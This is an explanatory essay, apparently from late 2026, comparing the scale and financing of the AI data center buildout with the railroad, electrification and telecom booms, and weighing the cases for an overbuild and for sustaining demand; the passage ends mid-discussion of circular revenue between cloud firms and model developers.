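# How the AI data center boom compares with the railroad, electrification and telecom booms

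## How large AI spending is beside earlier booms

The AI data center boom is the surge in construction and equipment buying by technology companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, meant to expand computing capacity for artificial intelligence. A data center is a building that houses computers and their power and cooling systems. The data centers that companies now build for AI hold thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit the arithmetic of AI models and come mostly from the American company Nvidia. Since 2025, economists and investors have compared this boom with earlier ones in American history, chiefly railroads, electrification and telecommunications, partly to gauge its size and partly because some of those booms ended badly.

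Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips. Much of the capex on AI comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centers, here meaning Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Even after adjusting for inflation, dollar totals are a poor way to compare booms 150 years apart, because the economy has grown so much. Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, puts spending on the nineteenth-century railroads at about $173 billion in today's money and projected spending on AI data centers at $10.3 trillion, about sixty times as much. Most comparisons therefore use the share of GDP, which is a year's spending divided by the value of everything the country produced that year. By that measure, the larger of these two booms is less than twice the size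 of the smaller.

Railroad companies laid well over 100,000 miles of line between 1865 and 1890, including the first routes to the Pacific. Between about 1905 and 1925, utilities built power stations and ran lines to factories and homes. From 1996 to the early 2000s, telecom companies buried long-distance fiber-optic cable to carry internet traffic. Most of the comparisons also include the interstate highways, which the government paid for from 1956 on.

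### From Nvidia's sales to 2 percent of GDP

The comparison spread with "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy", a July 2025 essay by Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), Kedrosky relayed an unnamed analyst's speculation that AI capex might come to about 2 percent of US GDP that year, "given a standard multiplier".

The calculation starts from the data center sales that Nvidia reports every quarter. Few builders of AI capacity can do without the company's products. One reader who reconstructed the calculation got total AI capex of $312 billion a year. Nvidia sold about $39 billion of data center products in the quarter that ended in April 2025, or $156 billion at an annual rate, so the $312 billion figure follows if Nvidia's products make up half of all AI capex. The reader then doubled that figure to $624 billion and divided it by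 a GDP of $30 trillion to get 2.08 percent, which agrees with the essay.

The estimate doubles AI capex to include a multiplier, the total rise in output that follows from a dollar of new spending once the electricians and suppliers who earn it have spent it again. That is a reasonable way to estimate the effect on the economy, but it doesn't measure the size of the investment. Without the multiplier, AI capex is $312 billion, or 1.04 percent of GDP. The usual figures for railroads and telecom don't include a multiplier, so 1 percent is the comparable figure for AI. Even that is a little high, because it compares Nvidia's worldwide sales with U.S. GDP.

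Kedrosky also wrote that AI data center capex was "likely around 20% of the peak spending on railroads, as a percentage of GDP". He was comparing two shares of GDP, though some readers thought he meant that the railroads had once absorbed 20 percent of GDP. Readers who discussed the essay took from it figures of about 1.2 percent for AI and 6 percent for the railroads at their peak, which give a ratio of 20 percent. With the 2 percent figure for AI, the ratio would have been a third, so he seems not to have applied the multiplier here.

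By December 2025, Kedrosky had raised his widely cited estimate. He told Krugman (2025), in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, that AI capex was probably running at over $1 trillion a year, that it had made up more than half of US growth in the first half of 2025, and that it had arguably kept the country out of recession. A trillion dollars is more than 3 percent of GDP, three times his July figure before the multiplier.

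It is hard to see how spending could have reached $1 trillion. Kedrosky said that he adds up the figures companies release, and granted that they make giant announcements partly to deter competitors and hoard capacity. Such plans may well exceed what the companies spend in the year. The five hyperscalers' worldwide capex for all of 2025 was little more than $400 billion. Official statistics add up to $1 trillion only if software is included. The economics newsletter Apricitas added up data center construction, computers and all business software and got just over $1 trillion at an annual rate, about 3.5 percent of GDP. More than $750 billion of that was software, only part of which is related to AI.

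### Van Nieuwerburgh's table

Many of the 2026 headlines trace back to Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School. He circulated a draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) in March and presented a revised version at the Brookings Institution in September. For each boom, he averages annual investment as a share of GDP over several years. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports the revised railroad and telecom figures.

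| Boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | below 3.63% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | below 3.63% |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI data centers, forecast | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) |

In September, Van Nieuwerburgh added canals to the list of booms that AI would exceed. The March and September versions rank railroads, telecom and AI in the same order, but the estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The estimated size of the telecom boom rose by more than a third between the two versions, even though both cover the same years of that boom.

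A 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment, or $8.2 billion in all. Five such campuses would draw a gigawatt and cost $41 billion. In March Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied that cost per gigawatt by 200 gigawatts, the most that announced and planned projects might add by 2032, to get a forecast of $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that is 2.8 percent of GDP, assuming GDP grows 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

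For the September version, he sorted the projects by whether and when they would likely be finished. About 183 gigawatts would open by 2032 and another 117 gigawatts later, while 227 gigawatts would never be completed. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion of his $10.3 trillion total is then what builders spend before 2033 on campuses that open later, whose full cost would be $4.8 trillion. Because the total includes this early spending, it could rise from March to September while the forecast for finished capacity fell. Over eight years, the total averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of a GDP that averages some $35 trillion.

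The 3.63 percent depends on a great deal of building that has not happened yet. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the United States has about 57 gigawatts of data center capacity installed. That is less than a third of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects builders to add.

### Smaller than the railroads, and larger

In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compares spending in a single year of each boom: 6.0 percent of GDP for the railroads in 1870, 2.0 percent for the highways, 1.2 percent for telecom and 1.6 percent for AI. By his figures, AI is about a quarter the size of the railroads, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put it at 1.6 times their size.

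Both railroad figures can be right, because railroad building came in waves, and spending that reaches 6 percent of GDP in its peak year can easily average 2.24 percent over two decades. The two AI figures also cover different kinds of spending. Tunguz first published his in November 2025, using the earnings reports and spending guidance of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. His figure therefore covers money that companies had spent or were about to spend, while most of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion is future spending.

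The hyperscalers' actual spending falls in between. The five companies' capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to a little over $400 billion in 2025, or 1.3 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would be 2.5 percent of GDP if GDP grows by 5 percent. These shares compare worldwide capex with American GDP, so they overstate what the companies invest in the United States. They also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out the data centers that developers and smaller firms pay for. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), adds OpenAI, Anthropic and other start-ups to the five and expects spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years, which he puts at 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

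On these numbers, AI spending in 2026 is well above the telecom boom by either measure. It is roughly level with an average railroad year and less than half of the railroads' peak. To reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average, spending would have to be about 4.2 percent of GDP in each of the six years after 2026, assuming the hyperscalers' capex is a fair estimate of AI spending in 2025 and 2026.

Press accounts tend to confuse either a forecast with what has already happened or a boom's average with its peak. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the buildout was "on track" to become the biggest bet of all (quoted in Goddard, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, 2026). A day later, Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that it was already the largest in American history (*The AI Economy*, 2026). A Columbia Business School article about a draft by one of the school's professors compared his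 2.8 percent figure for AI with the railroad boom "at its peak", although his railroad figure is a 25-year average.

### How far to trust the shares

The railroad figures are the least reliable. Official US GDP figures begin in 1929, so economic historians have had to estimate earlier GDP from censuses and business records. Where these estimates leave out the food and goods that farm families made for themselves, they understate GDP and overstate the railroads' share of it. The 6 percent peak is also somewhat suspect because sources disagree about its date. Tunguz dates it to 1870 and traces it, through an investment firm, to a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer. Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure*, which relies on the research firm Exante Data, puts the same figure in the 1880s.

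In an October interview for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled his historical figures on different bases and that the railroad estimate may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, EconoTimes reported. The nearest counterpart to the trains in a data center is the computing equipment, which makes up two-thirds of the AI figure. Counting only buildings and power would lower the AI forecast from 3.63 to about 1.15 percent of GDP, half the railroad figure. It would be better to add the trains to the railroad figure, which would narrow AI's lead by an amount that nobody has yet worked out.

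The data are better for the present boom, but their categories don't match AI spending well. Krugman complained that the usual shortcut, adding up information equipment and software in the national accounts, includes some spending that isn't on AI and misses a lot of AI spending that goes into buildings. The research group Epoch AI uses a more careful method. It adds together spending on computers and peripherals above the earlier trend, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis; data center construction, from the Census Bureau; and its own estimate for networking equipment. This limits the count to the United States, whereas the hyperscalers' capex figures are worldwide. The method's weak point is its use of the trend, because it counts any above-trend burst of ordinary computer buying as AI and misses AI servers that replaced other purchases.

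Spending on imports also adds nothing to GDP, which measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up all spending and subtract whatever came from abroad. When a company installs a $40,000 GPU from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $40,000, and GDP does not change. Memory comes from abroad too. Two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of memory, according to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026). The spending that does count toward American GDP is mostly for construction, electrical work and equipment made in domestic factories.

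The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) attributes 80 percent of the rise in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology. The boom adds less to GDP than to demand, because demand includes imported goods, which are subtracted when GDP is calculated, and the same article notes that most of the hardware in US data centers is imported. Spending equal to 2.5 percent of GDP can therefore raise GDP by less than 2.5 percent.

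### Did AI spending prevent a recession?

Kedrosky told Krugman that, according to a new OECD report, the United States would arguably have been in recession in the first half of 2025 without AI capital spending. His July essay had already suggested that the economy, which shrank slightly in the first quarter, might have shrunk at a rate closer to 2.1 percent without data center investment. The recession claim still has to hold after subtracting imported equipment, which does not add to GDP.

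Single quarters are a poor guide to growth in 2025 because companies rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs and then cut back. Kedrosky (2025) himself pointed to the subsequent collapse in imports in *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything*. Combining the first two quarters evens out this swing. According to figures the government published in 2025, GDP fell at an annual rate of about 0.6 percent in the first quarter and rose at 3.8 percent in the second, leaving it about 0.8 percent higher at midyear than at the end of 2024. AI would have had to add more than 0.8 percent of GDP within those six months for the economy to have shrunk without it.

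Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found a smaller effect. They calculated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage point larger than it would have been if spending on data centers and related technology had stayed on its 2011–2022 trend. This is below 0.8 percent even though their count is generous, as it includes software, research and power construction, and covers everything that had built up above the trend by then, not just the first half of 2025.

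Kedrosky's own arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If AI capex made up more than half of growth, the economy would still have grown slowly without it. There would have been a recession only if its contribution had exceeded total growth. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate was closer to that threshold. He wrote that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, but he did not say whether he had subtracted imports.

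The thought experiment also understates how well the rest of the economy would have done without the data centers, because it assumes nothing would have replaced them. The buildout has pushed up the price of labor and electricity and reduced home construction, according to Slashdot's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Without it, some of the workers building data centers would have been building houses.

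## The view that the boom is an overbuild heading for a bust

An overbuild is capacity beyond what customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. The size of the spending does not by itself predict a bust, though people who expect an overbuild in AI often start from it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares AI with six earlier investment booms. Relative to GDP, the Japanese commercial property boom of the 1980s and the later Australian mining boom were more than five times as large as AI investment in mid-2025. Yet growth slowed most after the American dot-com boom, which was small by comparison. Six booms are too few to establish a rule, but these six do not suggest that larger booms lead to worse busts.

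The better case for a bust concerns how companies decide what to build and where they get the money.

### Why rivals build too much

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. A textbook version of such a contest shows why firms overspend. Suppose five firms compete for profits of $100 billion, and each firm's share of the profits equals its share of total spending. Each firm does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same, which leaves it $4 billion ahead. If one of them cut back to $10 billion, its share would drop from 20 percent to 13.5 percent and it would end up only $3.5 billion ahead. So the five firms spend $80 billion in total, although they would divide the same profits in the same way if each spent half as much.

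In Rungcharoenkitkul's fuller model, which uses figures from company accounts and published deals, AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, so that lower prices bring in few extra customers. These estimates depend on the assumption that building early and heavily wins a lasting share of the market. If customers can switch freely between AI suppliers, a firm gains less by building first.

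Builders also have to commit long before they know what customers will want. Permits and grid connections alone can take several years, and by the time the first new capacity opens, much more is under construction. As construction spending outgrows profits, companies borrow, and they owe interest even if customers don't come.

Builders get into trouble when demand falls short of expectations or lenders stop lending. Most of the cost of a railroad, a cable or a data center comes before the first sale, and running it costs comparatively little. An owner short of customers is therefore better off cutting prices than leaving capacity idle, as long as the price covers the running costs. When every owner does this, prices settle at a level that covers power and staff but leaves too little to repay lenders.

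Owners who can't pay must then sell. AI hardware has few other uses, so the likely buyers are AI companies with the same problem. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from these forced sales grow with debt, and one firm's failure can spread to others through the stakes AI companies hold in one another. Berezin (2025), a strategist at BCA Research, adds that in earlier booms the fall in capex weakened the economy, which pushed asset prices down again.

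The model also implies that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust. It compares larger and smaller versions of the AI boom, so this can be true even though the size of past booms in different industries and countries has been a poor guide to what followed.

### The railroads and the panic of 1873

American railroad companies doubled their network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, Ahamed wrote in Fortune. The stock market was still small, so they raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans. Their spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year.

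The railroad bust began in the bond market, when a financial crisis in Europe led investors to sell American railroad bonds. Soon there were more bonds for sale than buyers would take. The Northern Pacific, one of the companies short of money, was building through thinly settled country that would supply little traffic for years. Its banker, Jay Cooke & Company, could not sell enough of the railroad's bonds and failed in September 1873, setting off a panic.

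Roughly 18,000 businesses disappeared within two years, and unemployment had reached about 14 percent by 1876, according to an account quoted in NextDraft's *The Elephant in the Boom*. The unemployment figure is a rough estimate because the government did not yet measure it. The railroads were not the only cause of the depression, which also hit much of Europe. But a railroad that depended on selling new bonds could not continue once investors stopped buying them, however good its prospects.

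Construction later recovered, and companies laid most of the 1865–1890 period's track after the panic. Ahamed counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Many investors who correctly believed in 1872 that the country needed far more railroads still lost money.

### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

Telecom companies built networks for traffic that did not arrive in time. In the late 1990s, executives and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three. The claim had been roughly true for a short period around 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, found that by the late 1990s traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold in three years.

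Rival companies planned networks around the faster rate, each expecting a large share of the same traffic. Capital spending by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

Engineers were meanwhile increasing the capacity of each fiber by sending many colors of light through it at once, each carrying its own signal. In the mid-1990s a typical long-distance fiber carried one signal of 2.5 gigabits per second. By about 2001 the best commercial equipment could send 80 signals of 10 gigabits per second each, or 320 times as much. A company could add capacity by replacing the equipment at the ends of a cable, and competitors that had borrowed to dig new trenches had to match its prices.

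The Economist estimated that telecom companies owed about $1 trillion by 2002. Twenty-three of them went bankrupt in a wave that ended with WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. WorldCom had also falsified its accounts, so the fiber glut does not fully explain its failure.

The best-known measure of the glut is that only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use in 2002, a figure from an article that year by Yochi Dreazen in The Wall Street Journal. It makes the mistake look somewhat worse than it was. Digging a trench costs much more than the fiber that goes into it, so even a well-planned network would have included many spare strands, left unused until they were needed. The bankruptcies are better evidence that companies had built more than they could pay for.

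Technical progress in AI could hurt lenders who counted on decades of steady rent from data centers. Better chips and software might multiply what existing data centers can do, as the new optical equipment did for fiber. Van Nieuwerburgh worries more that older buildings will become obsolete, because new chips need denser power and cooling that those buildings can supply only after a costly refit.

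### The electric utility holding companies

The collapse of the electric utility holding companies around 1930 resulted more from debt than from spare capacity. During the 1920s, these companies bought control of local utilities and then of one another, borrowing at each level. If a utility has $100 million of assets, half of it financed by debt, its shares are worth $50 million. A holding company buys those shares with half the price borrowed, and a second holding company buys the first one's shares the same way. The owners at the top have put in $12.5 million, and they lose all of it if the utility's assets fall in value by one-eighth.

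The best known of the pyramids, Samuel Insull's Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932, and Congress restricted such structures in 1935. Electricity use had fallen much less than industrial production, which suggests that layers of debt can turn a modest fall in income into a collapse. The case is weak evidence of an overbuild, because the Depression also ruined many companies that had built nothing.

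### How often such booms end in a bust

According to a passage quoted in NextDraft, the Bank for International Settlements has compared AI with the dot-com boom, the electrification boom of the late 1920s, Britain's railways in the 1840s and the canals of the 1830s. Investment collapsed after all four, but because the list includes only booms that failed, it can't show how often booms fail.

William Gildea tried to find how often booms end in busts by starting from technologies instead of crashes. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that he went through nearly 800 technologies from three centuries and found some 200 booms that required a physical buildout. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent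 within three years of their peak.

Warren and Gildea do not say how large a rise counted as a boom or how large a fall as a bust, and the result is sensitive to both. If a bust meant a fall of at least half, a median fall of 58 percent would follow largely from the definition. Starting with 800 technologies guards against picking only famous crashes, but the rate of three in four was calculated from the 200 that qualified as booms. A steady buildout that never excited investors might not qualify, and historians may be quicker to call something a boom when it ended badly. Leaving out quiet successes would make the failure rate too high.

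Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, also took care to include technologies that never had a bubble (a period when prices rise above what later income justifies), such as the laser and polyester. They studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970 and tested their conclusions on 30 later ones. They found bubbles more likely where investors could buy shares in companies devoted to the new technology, where nobody yet knew who would profit from it, and where inexperienced investors could easily enter the market.

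Goldfarb and Kirsch use Charles Brush's electric arc lights as an example. Electric company shares had a bubble in 1882 in London, where small investors could buy shares and pay up to two weeks later, but not in Cleveland, where a circle of wealthy local people financed Brush's business. Because the technology was the same in both cities, Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to how people could invest in it.

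*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) found bubbles after 73 percent of 51 major innovations, according to a summary by the investment newsletter Valens Research. That is close to Gildea's count, but the paper looked for bubbles in share prices, whether or not companies had overbuilt, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

Price records for the stock market as a whole suggest lower odds of a bust. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, found 394 months in which the market stood at least 50 percent higher than three years before. Within five years, prices had risen by another 50 percent after 144 of those months and had lost the whole gain after only 50. In the rarer cases where prices had doubled, full reversals outnumbered further doublings by ten to seven. Many of these months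 belong to the same few booms, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. In single industries, a boom raised the chances of both a crash and another boom.

The results differ partly because the counts start at different points. Gildea measured falls from the peak, which nobody can identify until prices have dropped, while Goetzmann and colleagues started from a rise that investors could see at the time. Single technologies are also riskier than a broad industry or the whole market. Gildea's rate is therefore a reason to expect a serious fall at some point, but it does not mean AI shares have a three in four chance of losing half their value from today's prices.

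Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two traits with past busts: investors can buy companies devoted to it, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. They add that revenue has so far kept up, unlike in earlier busts.

### The turn to debt

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centers out of profits and carried less debt than most companies. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 their capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow (the money their businesses bring in before investment) for the first time. They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or spending their savings, or get someone else to build for them.

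The change is already visible in the bond market. Torsten Slok, an economist quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), calculates that AI accounts for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Companies are also turning to private credit, loans that investment funds make directly to borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit. They expect the total to reach between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.

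Private lenders charge AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. This suggests that lenders see AI as an ordinary risk, while the high share prices of AI companies imply that shareholders expect extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

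Overall, the AI boom still depends less on debt than the railroads did. Morgan Stanley expects debt to supply about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for additional computing from 2025 through 2028, compared with more than three-quarters for the railroads. But the debt mostly goes toward the buildings and power supply, while the hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power supply, about the same share as for the railroads.

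In January Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. By June the BIS was more pessimistic and predicted a reckoning for the boom in its annual report, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, shows how a company can build with borrowed money and report little of the debt. The campus will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, or about 90 percent of the cost. Meta's own debt was 25 percent of its assets at the end of that year.

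The $30 billion probably leaves out most of the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's average costs, buildings and power for 2 gigawatts would come to $26 billion and computing equipment to another $56 billion. If Meta pays for that equipment itself, the debt is only about a third of what the finished campus will cost.

The borrowers are special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that each own one project and borrow against it. Their lenders wanted 20 years of steady rent, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. Meta therefore signed five four-year leases, which run from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. At each renewal, it can give up some or all of the campus. The part it gives up is then put up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a minimum fixed in the contract. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion,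 Meta would owe $8 billion. This promise is called a residual value guarantee because it covers what the asset is still worth when its first use ends.

Accounting rules allow Meta to keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet until it renews the lease or leaves. The rating agency Moody's found that the hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets.

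Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Over the life of the bonds, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through its rent. In exchange, Meta protects its credit rating and keeps looking like a software company, which investors value more highly than one that owns a lot of heavy infrastructure.

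The guarantee also shifts some of the losses in a bust from lenders to Meta. Many lenders to railroads and telecom companies lost their money when the borrowers failed. Hyperion's lenders can turn to Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, and Standard & Poor's rated their bonds one notch below Meta's own. But the campus is most likely to sell below the minimum when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Meta could least afford to pay. Other hyperscalers might be moving their work from rented data centers into buildings they own at the same time, which would push prices down further.

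Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that in big buildouts "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt", and that many of the investments then fail. But in March he wrote that it would be "premature to conclude that the sector poses systemic risk" of the kind that past credit booms created. AI companies account for only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's loans, which supports his view for now.

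## The view that demand supports the spending

People who think the boom is sound mostly accept the history of the telecom bust but deny that it applies to AI. Telecom companies borrowed to build for traffic that was still years away, while AI companies, in this view, can't build fast enough for the customers they already have.

In March 2026, tenants had already leased 89 percent of the data center capacity under construction in North America, according to Exponential View's *data to start your week ai buildout* (2026). By contrast, most long-distance fiber carried no traffic in 2002. But according to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, the tenants are mainly hyperscalers and neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing). A lease therefore shows that another AI company expects demand, as telecom companies also did.

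The price of computing is better evidence, because capacity at short notice is cheap in a glut. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in its prospectus that computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The largest builders could also survive a mistake that would have ruined a telecom start-up, because Amazon would still have its stores and Microsoft its software if AI disappointed. But this protection shrinks as spending grows. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027 and write that the companies "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". The neoclouds have no such protection. Parekh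 (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, reported that in one week of October 2026, shares in three of them fell by 15 to 20 percent and the yield on bonds of the largest, CoreWeave, passed 15 percent.

Shortages also limit how far builders can get ahead of demand. In March, Exponential View put planned American capacity at 241 gigawatts, but two-thirds of it was stalled, largely by a lack of grid connections and workers. Politics may slow construction further. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers, a Glass Half Full* that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November after promising to pause or slow data center building, and that those states have more than 40 percent of planned capacity. But shortages can also make demand look higher than it is, because companies that fear missing out order early and order more than they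 need.

### Revenue and the cost of data centers

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to also cover the cost of the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years.

Their post defines neither cost nor revenue, but an earlier calculation by their publisher, Exponential View, suggests what they mean. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* reports that the calculation compared $25 billion of AI revenue outside China in the first quarter of 2026 with $21 billion of depreciation, the loss of an asset's value through wear and obsolescence. Revenue therefore covered 119 percent of depreciation. If the November estimate uses the same definitions, coverage has improved a good deal since the spring.

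Depreciation is only part of the cost, however. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If everything in it lasted six years on average, depreciation would be $6.3 billion a year. Investors who wanted a 7 percent return would need another $2.7 billion a year while the data center was new. The full yearly cost would be $9.9 billion, more than one and a half times depreciation, and revenue equal to 143 percent of depreciation would cover only about 90 percent of it. This result depends heavily on how long the chips last.

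A much harsher measure divides revenue by everything companies are spending on construction. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* divides the $63.2 billion of revenue supported by filings and executives' statements by about $690 billion of planned capex for 2026, which gives coverage of 9 percent. This comparison is too severe because it sets current revenue against spending on data centers that have not opened yet, but it does show how much of the boom depends on future customers.

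Growth of 64 percent a year for two years would multiply revenue by about 2.7. Suppose the data centers in service cost $100 a year and bring in $143. Two years later, revenue would have to be about $385 to cover costs, so the estimate implies that yearly costs will nearly quadruple. If revenue grew half as fast, by 32 percent a year, it would reach only $249 and cover 65 percent of the cost. Builders could avoid part of the shortfall by cutting chip orders that suppliers haven't delivered, as Warren and Gildea note, but they could not recover what they had already spent on building the data centers.

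AI revenue has lately grown much faster than the committed data centers need. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, puts it at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier, or about 43 percent growth a quarter. The data centers need only 13 percent a quarter, so on these figures growth could slow by two-thirds and still be enough.

The revenue totals are rough. Azhar's figures imply an annual rate of about $82 billion in October 2025, but Exponential View's own report put revenue for all of 2025 at $110 billion, according to a summary in CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*. The two estimates probably cover different things.

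Two years of fast growth also would not settle whether demand supports the spending. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to a Columbia Business School model, the American capacity built by 2032 will eventually need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year. That is ten times Azhar's figure for the whole world. To reach $3.55 trillion by the end of 2032, revenue would have to grow about 46 percent a year for six years.

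### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed the price of short-term computing. The loss also included $2 billion in noncash charges for matching employees' donations, so it is weak evidence of whether the company can sell its models for more than they cost to run. According to the prospectus, revenue per dollar spent on computing had risen from 40 cents to $2.08 (cited in Lorica, *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, 2026).

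Azhar reads the slowdown as a return to the pace of the whole AI market. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, objects that revenue grew little after July, which is not visible in the quarterly figure. Revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or $5.4 billion a month, at the end of July. A quarterly total of $17 billion then implies growth of a little over 4 percent a month in August and September, or about 65 percent a year.

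That is almost exactly the growth that the committed data centers need. But two months at one company are weak evidence, and the growth rate depends on what the $65 billion measured. If it was the pace on the last day of July rather than the month's average, growth was closer to 6.6 percent a month, according to an estimate relayed by Zhao in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. At that rate, revenue would more than double in a year.

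OpenAI had also disappointed investors. Lü (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Yicai that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, while many had expected nearly $70 billion.

One percent of firms account for 80 percent of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data from the payments company Ramp in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). In September these firms spent about $9,570 per employee, 3 percent less than in July, while the median firm spent $15.70. The share of firms paying for AI kept rising, but if new customers spend like the median firm, it takes hundreds of them to replace one heavy user of the same size. Ramp's clients are disproportionately start-ups, so the gap may be narrower in the economy as a whole.

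Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. A company that grew twelvefold in a year could plausibly afford that, but not if its growth stopped. According to Zhao, about 80 percent of the commitments in an earlier version of the prospectus could not be canceled.

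### Money that circulates inside the industry

Some AI revenue comes from a cloud company investing in a model developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. One objection, made on ComSoc, an engineering society's technology blog, is that much of the demand is then "the two parties transacting with each other". If the developer spends a $10 billion investment this way, the cloud company can report $10 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid.

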